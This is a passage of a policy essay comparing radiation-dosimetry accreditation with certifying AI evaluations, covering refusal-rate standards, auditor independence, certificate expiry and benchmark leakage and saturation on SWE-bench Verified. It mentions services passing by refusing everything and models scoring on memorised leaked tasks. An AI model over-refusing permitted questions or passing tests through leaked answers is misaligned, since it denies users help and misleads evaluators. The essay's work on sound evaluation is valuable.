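| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

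The last row prevents a service from passing by refusing everything. It does the same job as the unexposed badges in a neutron intercomparison.

The scheme otherwise differs sharply from dosimetry, because it sets an exact limit but has no approved instrument for measuring against it. The provider can write its own question bank and either run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it, although officials may run their own checks. One provider might ask bluntly for instructions to commit a crime, while another disguises the same request as fiction. Both could report 95%, even though the second provider's service would probably be safer.

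The result also depends on chance. A service that would refuse exactly 95% of all such questions has about a 57% chance of passing with a random sample of 300, and one with a true rate of 93% passes about one time in ten. The standard has no safety margin for sampling error. The standard does show that a government can attach legal consequences to an AI test without first solving the problem of reference standards. Without them, though, nobody knows how well the scores compare between companies or predict behaviour in use.

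Much of the Chinese standard also measures political conformity, so a high score is not evidence of safety as most Western evaluators mean it. A certifier elsewhere could use the paired tests for refusal without the list of forbidden subjects.

### Approving suites or accrediting laboratories

A regulator that sets a numerical threshold has a strong reason to approve suites. If the limit is 50% on hacking tasks and each accredited laboratory may choose its own tasks, a model might score 40% at one laboratory and 60% at another without either having made a mistake. A developer could then choose the laboratory with the harder suite to stay under the limit. With one approved suite, scores from different laboratories would at least be comparable.

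Approval also avoids repeating the same work at every laboratory. A basic type test with 15 settings, ten reference models and three repeats takes 450 complete runs, not counting tests of combined changes. It is cheaper for one institute to do this once and share the results, as PTB does with a dosimeter design.

One reason to approve laboratories rather than test suites is that suites go out of date quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra has already completed every test in AISI's hardest cyber range. At the recent pace, the leading models' time horizons would more than triple during a six-month approval process. The authority might therefore approve a test that could no longer distinguish between the models it was meant for.

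Results also depend heavily on the tester's skill, as GPT-5's coding scores with two different scaffolds showed. An approved suite could specify the better scaffold, but next year's model might need a different one. A good laboratory would look for that scaffold, and accreditation can examine whether a laboratory is competent to do so.

Accreditation bodies can handle changing methods with a flexible scope. The certificate describes a type of test rather than one fixed test, and the laboratory may introduce new versions after validating them by a procedure the assessors have already checked. An AI testing laboratory's scope might cover autonomous attacks on simulated corporate networks, with a minimum number of fresh tasks and a required search for the best scaffold. The laboratory could then replace the tasks without waiting for new approval.

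Accrediting laboratories first seems better for most purposes, because the standard and the accreditation bodies already exist, and intercomparisons would show how far competent laboratories disagree. Where a score has automatic legal consequences, a regulator should also approve the test suite, because an accredited laboratory with a bad suite would produce well-documented measurements of the wrong quantity. The regulator might approve only the suite's specification (the task class, the effort, the scorer and the decision rule) and let a custodian replace individual tasks.

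### Who pays the assessor

The developer's money can influence the result no matter who does the approving. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse to deal with this. It would accredit auditing firms under government oversight and collect fees from AI companies that opt in. It would also assign an auditor to each audit, so a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with repeat business.

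Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer supervised private auditors to direct testing by an agency, partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. They go too far in saying that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on companies and their chosen vendors, since government institutes such as AISI also test models. However, AISI needs the developer's permission to test a model before release.

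Good evidence from pollution auditing shows that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. In a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues left some plants to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Where plants chose their own auditors, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

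The experiment changed several things together, so it does not show that assignment alone would be enough. The checks also relied on a second team being able to measure the same chimney with a trusted instrument, and AI auditors have no equivalent. The clearinghouse's fees are opt-in, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out unless customers, insurers or the law give it a reason to join.

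Assurance firms have their own interests. The British roadmap counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, and projected growth to £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. A government hoping to grow an industry may be tempted to require more certificates than safety needs. Desai also praises a new product from an American accountants' association and AIUC, which combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents. Adding technical tests improves on paperwork alone, but people who recommend such products often sell them. A regulator should ask them for evidence that certified systems fail less often than similar uncertified ones.

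### Certify now or wait

Critics of early certification say that a standard could lock in the wrong measure, and there is plenty of support for this worry. The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025) presents a review by the Commission's researchers that found key shortcomings in AI benchmarks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and says there is little agreement on which risks matter most. Companies that have paid for certificates under one standard also have a reason to resist a better one.

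A common objection to waiting is that it leaves the decisions to developers, who already release models based on unapproved tests. American dosimetry did not wait for processors to perform well either. But its pilot tests used known doses, so the organisers could tell that poor results were the processors' fault, whereas a failed AI test might be due to a flaw in the test suite.

Zeuner and Couvreur suggest a way to start without a finished standard. The sponsor of a test would supply a list of required properties, and an accredited body would check the product against it. This is quick and makes clear what the certificate covers. But the sponsor can leave out any requirement it expects the product to fail, so for a dangerous capability the regulator should write the list.

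Another objection is that testing could cost small companies too much. A $2 million testing bill (an invented figure) would be trivial for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but it would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million. Large developers might welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Desai accepts that an assurance process too expensive for small firms would leave gaps in the market, and wants expectations to match the risk. California's revenue threshold spares small companies most of the burden, but revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a small company can release a capable model with downloadable weights. A public laboratory that tests such models at a reduced fee would be better than an exemption.

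False assurance is the hardest objection to answer. A customer may take "independently audited" to mean that the model is safe, when the auditor checked only whether the company followed its own procedures. Accreditation did not stop some American employers from using unsuitable badges, and an AI certificate would be easier to misread, because most buyers know less about what a model might do than a hospital knows about its isotopes.

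A certificate should state its scope clearly enough for a regulator to act on it, and its first lines should include what the laboratory did not test. For example, the laboratory might write that version 3 of a model, with its safeguards on, completed 31% of a named set of 400 network attacks at a stated budget, and that nobody tested the model with the safeguards removed or for help with biological weapons.

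## Keeping an approval valid

A certificate that reports how a model did on 400 network attacks also needs an end date, because the test can deteriorate and newer models can become too capable for it. In dosimetry, approvals usually have a fixed term and can end early if something goes wrong.

### Retests and early endings

NVLAP requires processors to pass new blind tests every two years, according to its handbook, Ho's *Ionizing Radiation Dosimetry* (2019). A processor that fails a category retests in the next available round. If NVLAP has no passing result within six months, it removes that badge model and category from the processor's scope until the processor passes. A processor that changes its badges or technique must pass with the new version before using it for accredited work. Ho warns that passing after several attempts may not count, which discourages processors from retrying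 until they pass by chance.

The Department of Energy sends assessors to each site once every three-year cycle, and the site must run its own blind tests in every category it is accredited for. For one neutron category, these must include both bare californium sources and ones whose neutrons have been slowed, so the tests would reveal a badge that reads correctly in only one of the two fields. A site may retake the official performance test at most twice. If it fails the second retest, it may lose some categories or be refused accreditation.

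In Germany, the verification interval depends on the kind of dosimeter. Verification of an electronic dosimeter normally lasts two years, according to the *Merkblatt über die Eichpflicht für Strahlenschutzmessgeräte* (2021), a leaflet from the state verification authority Eichverwaltung Baden-Württemberg. The owner can extend this to six years by checking the dosimeter with a radioactive check source. Another state's authority, LME Rheinland-Pfalz (2024), requires these checks at least every six months, with a record of the results. PTB also type-tests the check sources. Verification lapses early if the dosimeter exceeds its error limits, or if someone alters it or breaks a seal.

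Official passive badges have no such time limit, but PTB tests the services that read them. *PTB testing method for finger ring dosemeters has proven its effectiveness* (2008) describes yearly blind comparisons for ring badges that measure beta radiation. At least 90% of a service's readings for each design had to be within the limits, and every design had passed since the comparisons began six years earlier. An Austrian rule on the legal website JUSLINE requires yearly tests on a sample of the badges a service has issued, equal to 1% of the monthly issue but at least 20 badges and at most 100.

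ISO prefers a new evaluation of each dosimetry system every three years and accepts a gap of up to five. If the system or service changes significantly between evaluations, the service must consider a new evaluation and notify the national body that approves systems, if there is one. A new filter or detector can make the badge a different design, which needs its own type test.

### Fading, background and software

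Between retests, a service has to correct for changes in the badges. In a thermoluminescent crystal, some electrons escape from their traps before the laboratory heats the crystal, so the signal fades. The Department of Energy requires its sites to measure fading for twice the wearing period, up to a maximum of six months beyond the wearing period.

Suppose a crystal loses 2% of its signal a month, and the laboratory reads a three-month badge one month after the worker returns it. The signal from a dose received on the first day has faded by about 8%, and the signal from a dose received on the last day by 2%. The laboratory rarely knows when the worker received the dose, so it corrects for the average loss of 5% and may be wrong by up to about 3% either way.

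Natural background radiation adds to a badge's signal until it is read. At 0.06 mSv a month, a badge returned two months late has collected an extra 0.12 mSv, which could be mistaken for a real dose. Services use unworn control badges to estimate background, and some set deadlines. A sample label from MPA NRW, a German monitoring service, gives a January badge a use-by date of 31 March.

The machine that reads the badges can also drift, so sites in the Department of Energy's programme process some badges with known doses alongside the workers' badges. If the readings for those badges are outside the limits, the site must re-evaluate every badge processed since the last good check.

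Software can change a recorded dose even when the badge and reader work correctly. WELMEC's *Software Guide* (Guide 7.2, 2026) is advisory and mainly covers instruments such as water meters and taximeters, but countries can apply it to others. PTB has used an earlier edition for dosimeters that monitor a place. Under the 2026 edition, if someone changes an instrument's software without permission, the instrument must stop displaying results and flag them as invalid. The guide allows some updates without a new verification, but the instrument must log the time, the software's identity before and after the update and, if available, where the new software came from. Examiners also check for protection against two versions sharing one identifier.

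### How an evaluation suite ages

An evaluation suite can become inaccurate even though its files do not fade. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of benchmark flaws published from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them in 2023 or later. It lists leaked test data among the problems. It also cites a 2021 review that found similar complaints, including wrong answer labels and overused test sets, in several fields of machine learning.

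| What happens | How it shows | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks leak into training data | Scores are higher on old tasks than on equally hard new ones | Reading too high |
| Models reach the top of the scale | Strong models all score close to the maximum | Real differences disappear |
| Faulty tasks dominate the failures | Strong models fail the same tasks, often with correct solutions | Reading too low |
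| Someone updates the scorer or other software | A frozen model's score changes | Either direction |

An update is the easiest of these to control, if the custodian knows about it. A company that provides a scoring model over the internet could change the model but keep the same name, so WELMEC's rule about identifiers would be useful. The approval should name an exact version of the scorer and lapse if that version changes.

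Before a provider retires a scorer, the custodian can compare it with its replacement on stored outputs. If, out of 1,000 outputs, the new scorer passes 50 that the old one failed and fails 10 that the old one passed, the score rises by 4 percentage points even though the tested models have not changed.

### SWE-bench Verified

Even careful checking before release may not prevent these problems. In each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the problem description and the code, but not the tests used to check its fix. To create the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and removed those with apparent faults.

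By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

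They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description did not specify. For example, one test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three that the original programmers had fixed together.

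The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved honestly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best model. The same faults mattered less when models were weaker. A model that scores 50% fails 250 tasks, so the faulty tasks can explain at most a third of its failures. The best model, which scores 80.9%, fails about 96 tasks, and the faulty ones could explain up to 86% of those failures.

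OpenAI also found that tasks had leaked into training data. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning showed knowledge of the release notes for a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

OpenAI looked for leaks in other companies' models as well as its own. It gave GPT-5 the tasks and their solutions and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for 15 turns per task. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did this for one task given only the task's identifier.

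This is good evidence of leakage, but OpenAI published examples without a count of affected tasks, so nobody can subtract the effect from the scores. The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it could also have missed tests that accept bad fixes. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting the scores, advised other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

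The replacement soon had similar problems. On its 731 public tasks, leading models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. A model that failed all the broken tasks could not have scored much above 70%, so models must have passed some of them. Lax tests explain part of this, and models may also have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

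In both cases, OpenAI could decide only for itself when to stop using the benchmark. If a score has legal consequences, an authority has to make that decision for everyone.

### When models outgrow the scale

METR found that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate holds, the length will grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

Suppose an authority approves a suite for one year when the best model has a time horizon of 8 hours and the longest tasks take people 32 hours. The table assumes that a model's odds of success equal its horizon divided by the task's length, as was roughly true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

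| Months after approval | Best model's horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks | Success on 32-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 50% | 20% |
| 3.6 | 16 hours | 67% | 33% |
| 7.2 | 32 hours | 80% | 50% |
| 12 | About 80 hours | 91% | 71% |

After 7.2 months, the model's horizon equals the length of the longest tasks, and later estimates rely on extrapolation. By the end of the year, most tasks in the suite are so easy that they can't distinguish this model from a stronger one.

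Making the tasks longer would help only briefly. To last two years, the interval NVLAP uses, a suite would need tasks about 100 times as long as the best model's current horizon. At a horizon of 27 hours, each task would take 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The suite would be out of date before anyone had finished timing people on the tasks. METR's rate comes largely from software tasks and may not hold in other fields, but even half that rate would cause problems within a two-year approval.

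Dosimeters have an upper limit too. One official German badge is rated for doses from 0.1 mSv to 1 Sv, according to MPA NRW's *Liste der Prüfverfahren im akkreditierten Bereich* (2026). Above 1 Sv, its reading may be wrong by an unknown amount. This rarely matters, because 1 Sv is 50 times the European annual limit and workplace radiation does not increase rapidly from year to year.

A badge that has gone off its scale may still show beyond doubt that the worker has exceeded the annual limit. Likewise, if a model scores 98% on sound tasks that have not leaked, a certifier can be sure that it is above a threshold of 50%. But the certifier could not use the same suite to test for a second, much higher threshold, or to tell whether a new model is far more dangerous than one already under safeguards.

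### Sealed tasks and linked versions

To limit leaks and saturation, a custodian could keep a large bank of secret tasks and regularly replace part of the suite with new, harder ones. OpenAI also favours privately written tasks, although it acknowledges that they take a lot of resources. For tasks that become public, it recommends password protection and canary strings. These strings are unique markers that help keep the tasks out of training data, but only if developers filter for them.

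Frozen models could link each new version of an evaluation to the old one. Suppose a frozen model scores 50% on the old version and 40% on the new one. Its log-odds of success fall from 0 to −0.41, so the new version is harder by 0.41. A threshold of 60% on the old version has log-odds of 0.41, and subtracting 0.41 gives 0, so the equivalent threshold on the new version is 50%. This assumes the new tasks are harder by the same amount for every model, which the custodian should check with several different models.

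Replacing tasks makes long-term comparisons less reliable because each link adds error. If each link has a standard error of 3 percentage points, four links have a combined standard error of 3 × √4, or 6 points. The threshold could then be 10 points stricter or more lenient than the one the regulator set. The custodian would also need to keep adding stronger frozen models, since it can't learn much about how hard new tasks are from a model that fails nearly all of them.

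Keeping tasks secret prevents outsiders from finding faulty ones. Engineers could find the fault with `get_annotation` because they could read the test. If that task were in a sealed bank, a developer whose model failed it would have no way to object. A custodian could let a few outside reviewers inspect current tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and publish tasks once they leave the suite. The wider public would still learn of errors only after those errors had affected decisions.

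### Expiry tied to capability

German verification combines a fixed term with events that end it early. An AI authority could similarly approve a suite for 12 months or until any model scores above 80%, whichever comes first. After that, laboratories could report scores above 80% only as "above range" while they waited for the next version. In Germany, regular checks with check sources justify a longer term, but regular checks with frozen models would not, because they detect changes in the suite but not the arrival of stronger models.

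This makes expiry unpredictable. A developer might prepare for months to use a suite, only for the suite to expire a week before the test. The custodian would therefore need a replacement ready at all times. The authority would also have to know the scores of unreleased models, which a developer might prefer not to share.

Choosing the trigger requires auditing the tasks. If faulty tasks really limited honest scores on SWE-bench Verified to about 84%, a trigger of 90% would have ended the approval only if models had memorised some answers.

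### Automatic withdrawal

An authority could also set conditions for withdrawing a suite automatically, much as NVLAP removes a failed category after six months. It might do so if an audit finds faults in more than 5% of the tasks, if current tasks appear online, or if a frozen model's score changes by more than chance would explain. Companies with certificates based on the suite would then have less opportunity to argue for keeping it.

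Automatic withdrawal rules can cause false alarms. If a monthly check of a frozen model has a 5% chance of failing through bad luck, a sound suite has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Requiring a second, independent failure to confirm the first lowers the yearly chance of wrongly withdrawing approval to about 3%.

The authority must also decide what happens to results from a withdrawn suite. The Department of Energy's rule about re-evaluating earlier badges is a good example to follow, if laboratories keep full logs. A laboratory can often correct for a faulty answer key by rescoring the stored outputs, but if tasks have leaked, it has to retest the affected models with new tasks.

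Withdrawal may leave a period with no approved suite. If developers could release untested models during that period, a developer that expected a bad result would have a reason to leak the tasks. Existing safeguards should therefore stay in force, and new models that need the test should wait for the next version. Harmless models would have to wait too, so the authority should have the next version nearly ready before it approves the current one.
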